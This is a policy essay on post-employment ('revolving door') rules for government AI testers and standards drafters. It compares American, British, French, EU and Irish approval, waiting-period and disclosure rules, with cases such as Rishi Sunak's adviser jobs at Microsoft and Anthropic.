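The main defence of the revolving door is that it helps the government recruit. In 1977 a Senate committee warned that "overly stringent restrictions" hurt the government's ability to recruit and keep able people, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has long weighed this risk against conflicts of interest. The argument seems especially strong for AI because companies pay specialists far more than agencies can, so the prospect of a better job later may help make a few years of public service affordable. Former testers can also improve a company's own safety checks, as former inspectors may have done at audit firms.

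Some evidence from the states suggests that post-employment restrictions discourage people from running for office. Forty states had passed such restrictions for legislators by December 2025. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) uses the different dates of passage to compare states with and without them. Where the laws were in place, fewer new candidates ran, especially independents and moderates, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. Research on state utility commissioners, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues summarise, found that after restrictions took effect, commissioners served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private jobs. The restrictions lowered electricity prices for industrial customers only temporarily and did not change household prices.

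Legislators and utility commissioners are not scientists, though, and federal law places few limits on scientists who leave government. A former government scientist can join any company and advise it, and if she worked only on general guidelines, the law barely limits her contact with former colleagues. Few people can be turning down jobs at NIST because of section 207. The payroll study's estimate is consistent with this: a longer ban would reduce recruitment by 0.13 per cent, or 13 people for an agency that would otherwise recruit 10,000. But that estimate relies on an assumption about how strongly recruits respond to such bans, and it covers only the number of recruits, not their quality. An AI testing centre with a small staff could suffer badly if the few people it lost were the ones who knew how to break a model's safeguards.

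The recruitment argument is therefore a weak defence of the present law but a stronger objection to banning officials from working for any company they have tested. Because there are only a few leading developers, a tester under such a ban might have to leave her field, and no study has measured how many AI specialists would refuse a government job on those terms. Closer supervision would avoid this problem if supervisors could recognise leniency. They could check an evaluation by having another team repeat the test, but to check a general guideline they would first have to agree on how strict it should be.

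## Approval, waiting periods and disclosure in Britain, France and the European Union

American law lets former officials take any job but limits what they may do in it. Britain, France and the European Union ask many former officials to get clearance before they start a new job. In principle, a reviewer can then compare the job with the official's past decisions, something section 207 does not require. The protection this gives depends on the official's rank and on whether anyone can enforce the reviewer's decision.

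| | Britain | France | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ask | Former ministers, the top two grades of official, and other civil servants whose work touched the new employer | Former ministers, members of independent authorities and civil servants | All former officials |
| For how long | Two years, or usually one for staff below the senior grades | Three years | Two years |
| Who decides | The prime minister for most top officials, the department for other staff, and an independent adviser for former ministers | The HATVP for ministers, authority members and senior posts, and usually the employer for other staff | The institution the person left |
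| What the public sees | Advice on ministers and top officials, and summaries for other senior staff | Opinions the HATVP chooses to publish | A yearly list of cases involving senior officials |
| What follows a breach | For a former minister, a letter that is usually made public; the rules set no penalty for officials | Possible loss of the contract and prosecution | Disciplinary action, which can reduce a pension |

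### Which British officials have to ask

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts or secondment, and to special advisers (ministers' political aides). Their stated aims include avoiding reasonable concern that "the hope or expectation of future employment" with a particular firm or in a whole sector might influence an official. The inclusion of whole sectors is relevant to AI because an official who tests AI systems may hope to join any of several developers.

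In Britain, permanent secretaries, who run departments, and directors general, one grade below, must apply for approval of every job they want to take in the two years after leaving. The Civil Service Commission, an independent body, advises on their applications, and the prime minister usually decides. Permanent secretaries must also normally wait at least three months before starting a job outside government. More junior staff need to apply only if their circumstances meet one of seven criteria, and their own department decides.

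The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants and must follow the rules. Suppose the two invented NIST scientists had worked there instead. The tester would have to apply for approval because she had official dealings with the developer in her last two years. The drafter probably would too, because the rules also cover involvement in "developing policy affecting their prospective employer". The American permanent ban does not cover people who write general rules.

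But the department could approve both moves without conditions, and the public would probably never know, because departments publish summaries only for the senior grades and otherwise keep the process confidential. Even the summaries can be hard to interpret. Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, reported in *CCS business appointment rules advice, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) that it had made no decisions all year. Perhaps no senior official left for a relevant company, or perhaps someone left without applying.

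Whether a regulator's staff must ask permission to take an outside job depends on their employment status, not their power over companies. Staff of the Competition and Markets Authority are civil servants, so the rules cover them. Staff of the Information Commissioner's Office are not, and neither was Elizabeth Denham when she ran it. Fraser Sampson and Tony Porter held public appointments, which the text of the rules does not mention. Denham, who fined Facebook as commissioner, could therefore leave for a law firm without asking permission, while a junior civil service tester with no power to issue fines has to apply.

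### A committee without sanctions and its successors

Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and officials in the top two grades. Its advice had no basis in law and its powers to investigate were limited, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. Lord Pickles, its former chair, called it "toothless". If someone ignored the advice, ACOBA could only report the facts to Cabinet Office ministers, who decided what to do.

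The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025 and divided its work, according to *ACOBA’s closure* (2025). Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, and the most senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. A new Ethics and Integrity Commission reports on standards in public life generally, but the Cabinet Office minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), told Parliament that it would not be able to start investigations or take complaints.

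The change moved the administration of the rules but did little to strengthen their enforcement. If a former minister breaks the rules, Magnus writes to them, generally publishes the letter and may tell the prime minister. The government also expects ministers who seriously breach the ministerial code to give up their severance pay, which is worth three months' salary. The Institute for Government points out that nobody can make a former minister repay it without new legislation.

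Before the new arrangements, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which the Ethics and Integrity Commission later replaced, proposed in an interim report that the rules be written into employment contracts. It also proposed a two-year ban on joining a company for anyone who had "significant and direct responsibility" for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog identifies four areas of regulation needing reform in interim report*. That ban would probably stop a director of the AI Security Institute from joining a leading developer straight away, but it might also deter good candidates from becoming director.

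In April 2026 the Civil Service Commission announced a review of the rules for officials. In its consultation, *BARs Policy Review* (2026), it asked which sanctions or contractual duties could make people comply. In July the Ethics and Integrity Commission said that the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions, Civil Service World reported in *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). Durrant, in *The warning to Burnham is clear*, called the proposed changes sweeping and noted that an incoming prime minister would be responsible for them. In November the Institute for Government was still calling for reform, in *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*.

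### Rishi Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, was the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit and announced the creation of what became the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, days before ACOBA closed, it published its advice on two paid, part-time senior adviser jobs he wanted, one at Microsoft and one at Anthropic.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered whether either of Rishi Sunak's new jobs could be a reward. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic records that he had met the company once, at a round table in May 2023 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular, and the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

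He had more dealings with Microsoft. According to the *Advice Letter* (2025) on his Microsoft job, he announced the company's £2.5 billion investment in Britain and had a one-to-one meeting with OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft. His government passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business, which is hard to reconcile with favouring the company. The committee again found no decision that he could reasonably be thought to have made in anticipation of the job.

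These findings are reasonable, but the method detects favours in individual decisions much better than favours in general rules. Officials can search the files for a contract or merger that involved Anthropic, but that search would miss a preference for voluntary testing over binding law, which would have helped every developer equally. The committee accepted that some of Sunak's policies "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic, but treated this as a reason to impose conditions, not as evidence of a motive. It had little alternative, since almost any AI policy benefits some companies.

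Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024. He said that his background in finance and technology, more than his time in office, made him a natural fit for the role. He also said he would give his pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up. The pledge weakens any suspicion that he wanted the money, though a former prime minister may value such a post for other reasons.

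The date he gives for the first contact is useful because nobody has published one for Porter, Sampson or Denham. It rests on his own word, but the application is public, so journalists have a specific claim to check.

The conditions were almost the same for both companies:

- He could not use privileged information from his time in office, with no end date.
- For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government or its arm's-length bodies for the company, or use his government contacts to help it.
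- For the same period, he could not advise on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- His advice had to stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.
- He could not start any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

The third and fourth conditions go further than American law because they restrict advice given in private. But Sunak's conditions, like the HATVP's on Cédric O, covered only his own country's government and did not stop him from discussing AI law with officials in Brussels or Washington.

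The two years ran from his last day in office, and he had already been out for 14 months:

24 − 14 = 10 months.

The time limits therefore expired in July 2026. Only the condition on privileged information remains, along with any separate rules that apply to him as a member of Parliament. The committee presumably thought this was enough because AI policy changes so fast that inside knowledge soon loses its value. Contacts stay useful for longer, but the rules treat them the same way as inside knowledge.

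Compliance depended on Sunak and his employers. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the government and that it had procedures to keep him away from lobbying. Microsoft gave similar assurances. The letters required Sunak to report any change in his role but did not set out a way to check what he did.

### The French authority's power to say no

When a former minister applies to take a job, France's transparency authority, the HATVP, can approve it, approve it with conditions or declare it incompatible with the old post. A declaration of incompatibility is binding, so the HATVP can block a job, which ACOBA could not do. In 2022 the HATVP refused to let Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, a former transport minister, join the shipping group CMA CGM.

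The same law covers members of independent authorities, including the CNIL, which enforces data protection in France. A French counterpart of Denham would therefore have needed clearance to join a law firm. The HATVP rules on cases involving the most senior civil service posts, while employers handle most others and can refer to it those that raise serious doubts.

The HATVP publishes a special report and sends the file to prosecutors if a former minister or authority member defies it. A contract for a job it has ruled incompatible loses its legal effect. The criminal code also forbids officials from joining or investing in a company that they supervised, signed contracts with or made decisions about in the previous three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. The first condition in O's clearance closely follows this offence.

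Like the American permanent ban, the offence depends on a link between the official and a particular company. Someone who drafted a general standard for every AI developer would not usually have supervised any of them, so the offence would not usually apply. The HATVP can also consider whether a move would cast doubt on how the person did the old job, as it did in O's later applications, but only if it knows about the move.

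### Article 16 and the EU's own staff

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU officials, requires former staff to tell their institution about any new occupation, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving. The institution may forbid the job or impose conditions if it relates to the person's work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, the job is treated as approved.

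For 12 months after senior officials leave an EU institution, it must in principle also ban them from lobbying its staff for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years there. Each institution publishes a yearly list of the cases involving senior officials that it has assessed.

These rules cover the Commission officials who review draft AI standards from JTC 21. A reviewer who wanted to join an AI developer would have to report the job, and the Commission could attach conditions even if the reviewer had only handled general rules. But the lobbying ban and the published list apply only to senior officials, and most of the people who read drafts line by line are more junior.

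The European Ombudsman has found that EU institutions are reluctant to forbid staff from moving to industry jobs. In 2020 the Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, criticised the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for banks, for letting its executive director, Adam Farkas, leave to run a lobby group for large financial firms. The EBA had approved the move with conditions, but O'Reilly concluded that it should have forbidden the move. She also found that the EBA had not immediately cut off his access to confidential information when it learned of his plans. The EBA then adopted a stricter policy.

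In 2022 O'Reilly closed a wider inquiry in which her office examined 100 of the Commission's files. The Commission had approved nearly all the moves, often with conditions. She asked it to temporarily forbid jobs when it could not credibly monitor or enforce the conditions, and to make approval depend on the new employer publishing them. Publication would help rival companies, and officials who get a call from a former colleague, to recognise and report breaches.

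### Ireland's one-year rule

Ireland has no general approval system like these, but its lobbying law stops former ministers, special advisers and certain senior officials from lobbying their old department or colleagues for a year unless the Standards in Public Office Commission agrees. In 2020 Michael D'Arcy, a former junior finance minister, became head of an investment managers' association without asking for permission, and the commission had no power to punish him. Parliament later amended the law to let the commission fine people up to €25,000 and ban them from lobbying for up to two years.

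### What each kind of disclosure would expose

Most of these systems rely on publishing a job after someone has taken it. Officials could also report job talks while still in office, and public bodies could record who drafted which part of a standard. These disclosures cover different points at which a later job might affect a standard.

| What becomes known | General rule | Individual decision | Help after leaving |
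|---|---|---|---|
| The new job | Which contributors left for industry, but not what they wrote | Possible favours, if records name the decision-maker | Who might be using old contacts |
| Job talks in office | Whether a drafter was talking to a company the rule affects | Which decisions came after the talks began | Little |
| Who drafted what | Which person softened or hardened a passage | Little, unless the record covers test reports too | Little |

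Publishing the jobs that officials later take is the easiest of these reforms. But even if Britain published every job its AI testers took, outsiders could not check whether the testers had been lenient without also knowing who worked on which evaluation.

A record of job talks would have helped most in Sampson's case, if it had covered informal approaches. The British rules ask officials to contact their human resources department "as early as possible" and before making any commitment, but an official can discuss a job over dinner without committing to anything. EU staff must report any personal interest that could impair their independence in a matter they are handling, which should include a job offer. Like the American notices of job talks, these records are not normally made public, and they depend on officials recognising that a friendly chat has become a negotiation.

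Neither of these disclosures would show who weakened a general standard. A drafting history would, if it recorded who proposed each change and why. But companies could also use it to identify the drafters who had helped them, which they usually cannot do today. This might give drafters an incentive to weaken standards in the hope of a later job.

A delay would reduce that risk. A standards body could keep the drafting history confidential for, say, three years and then release it, or let an auditor compare it with staff departures in the meantime. A drafter could still tell a company privately what she had done, but the company would have only her word for it. The delay would also give staff some protection from lobbying and abuse while they worked on the standard. JTC 21 is strictly confidential, so it would have to change its practices considerably.

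### Whether the rules changed anyone's behaviour

Britain mostly publishes figures about activity. In his annual report, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) reported considering 61 applications from former ministers between 13 October 2025 and the end of March 2026. He reported how quickly he dealt with them, but not how many jobs he had advised against or how many people had broken the rules. For officials, Stuart (2026), who chairs the Civil Service Commission, reported that the Commission had published 21 cases by late February.

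Those figures cannot show whether any official behaved differently in office, and they exclude anyone who never applied. Gisela Stuart also warned that long waits can discourage people from engaging with the process. The Commission took about 11 working days to give provisional advice on ordinary paid jobs, but the applications spent another 41 days with other bodies. Officials are not supposed to accept a job before approval, so for some the wait is in effect a short cooling-off period.

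The audits she announced may be more informative. From April 2026, the Commission planned to check how departments apply the rules to staff below the top two grades, using those staff members' applications from the previous year. The audits would cover the AI Security Institute's testers, whose cases the public cannot otherwise see. They could show whether departments attach conditions consistently, but not whether a tester had been lenient with a developer.

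There is more evidence elsewhere that the rules changed what people did after leaving, or how institutions responded. The HATVP kept Djebbari out of a job, the EBA tightened its policy, and Ireland gave its regulator the power to impose sanctions after D'Arcy ignored the rule. These cases all involve ministers or very senior officials, and none shows whether the rules affected conduct in office. Djebbari might have made the same decisions as transport minister even if he had known that the HATVP would refuse him the job.

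Britain has a boundary similar to the salary threshold used in the American payroll study. Promotion to the lowest senior grade normally extends the time an official must follow the rules from one year to two, and makes any clearance decision public. Researchers could check whether specialists who later join AI companies turn down that promotion unusually often. The test would be imperfect because senior jobs also bring management work that many engineers dislike, but the Civil Service already holds the personnel records needed to try it.
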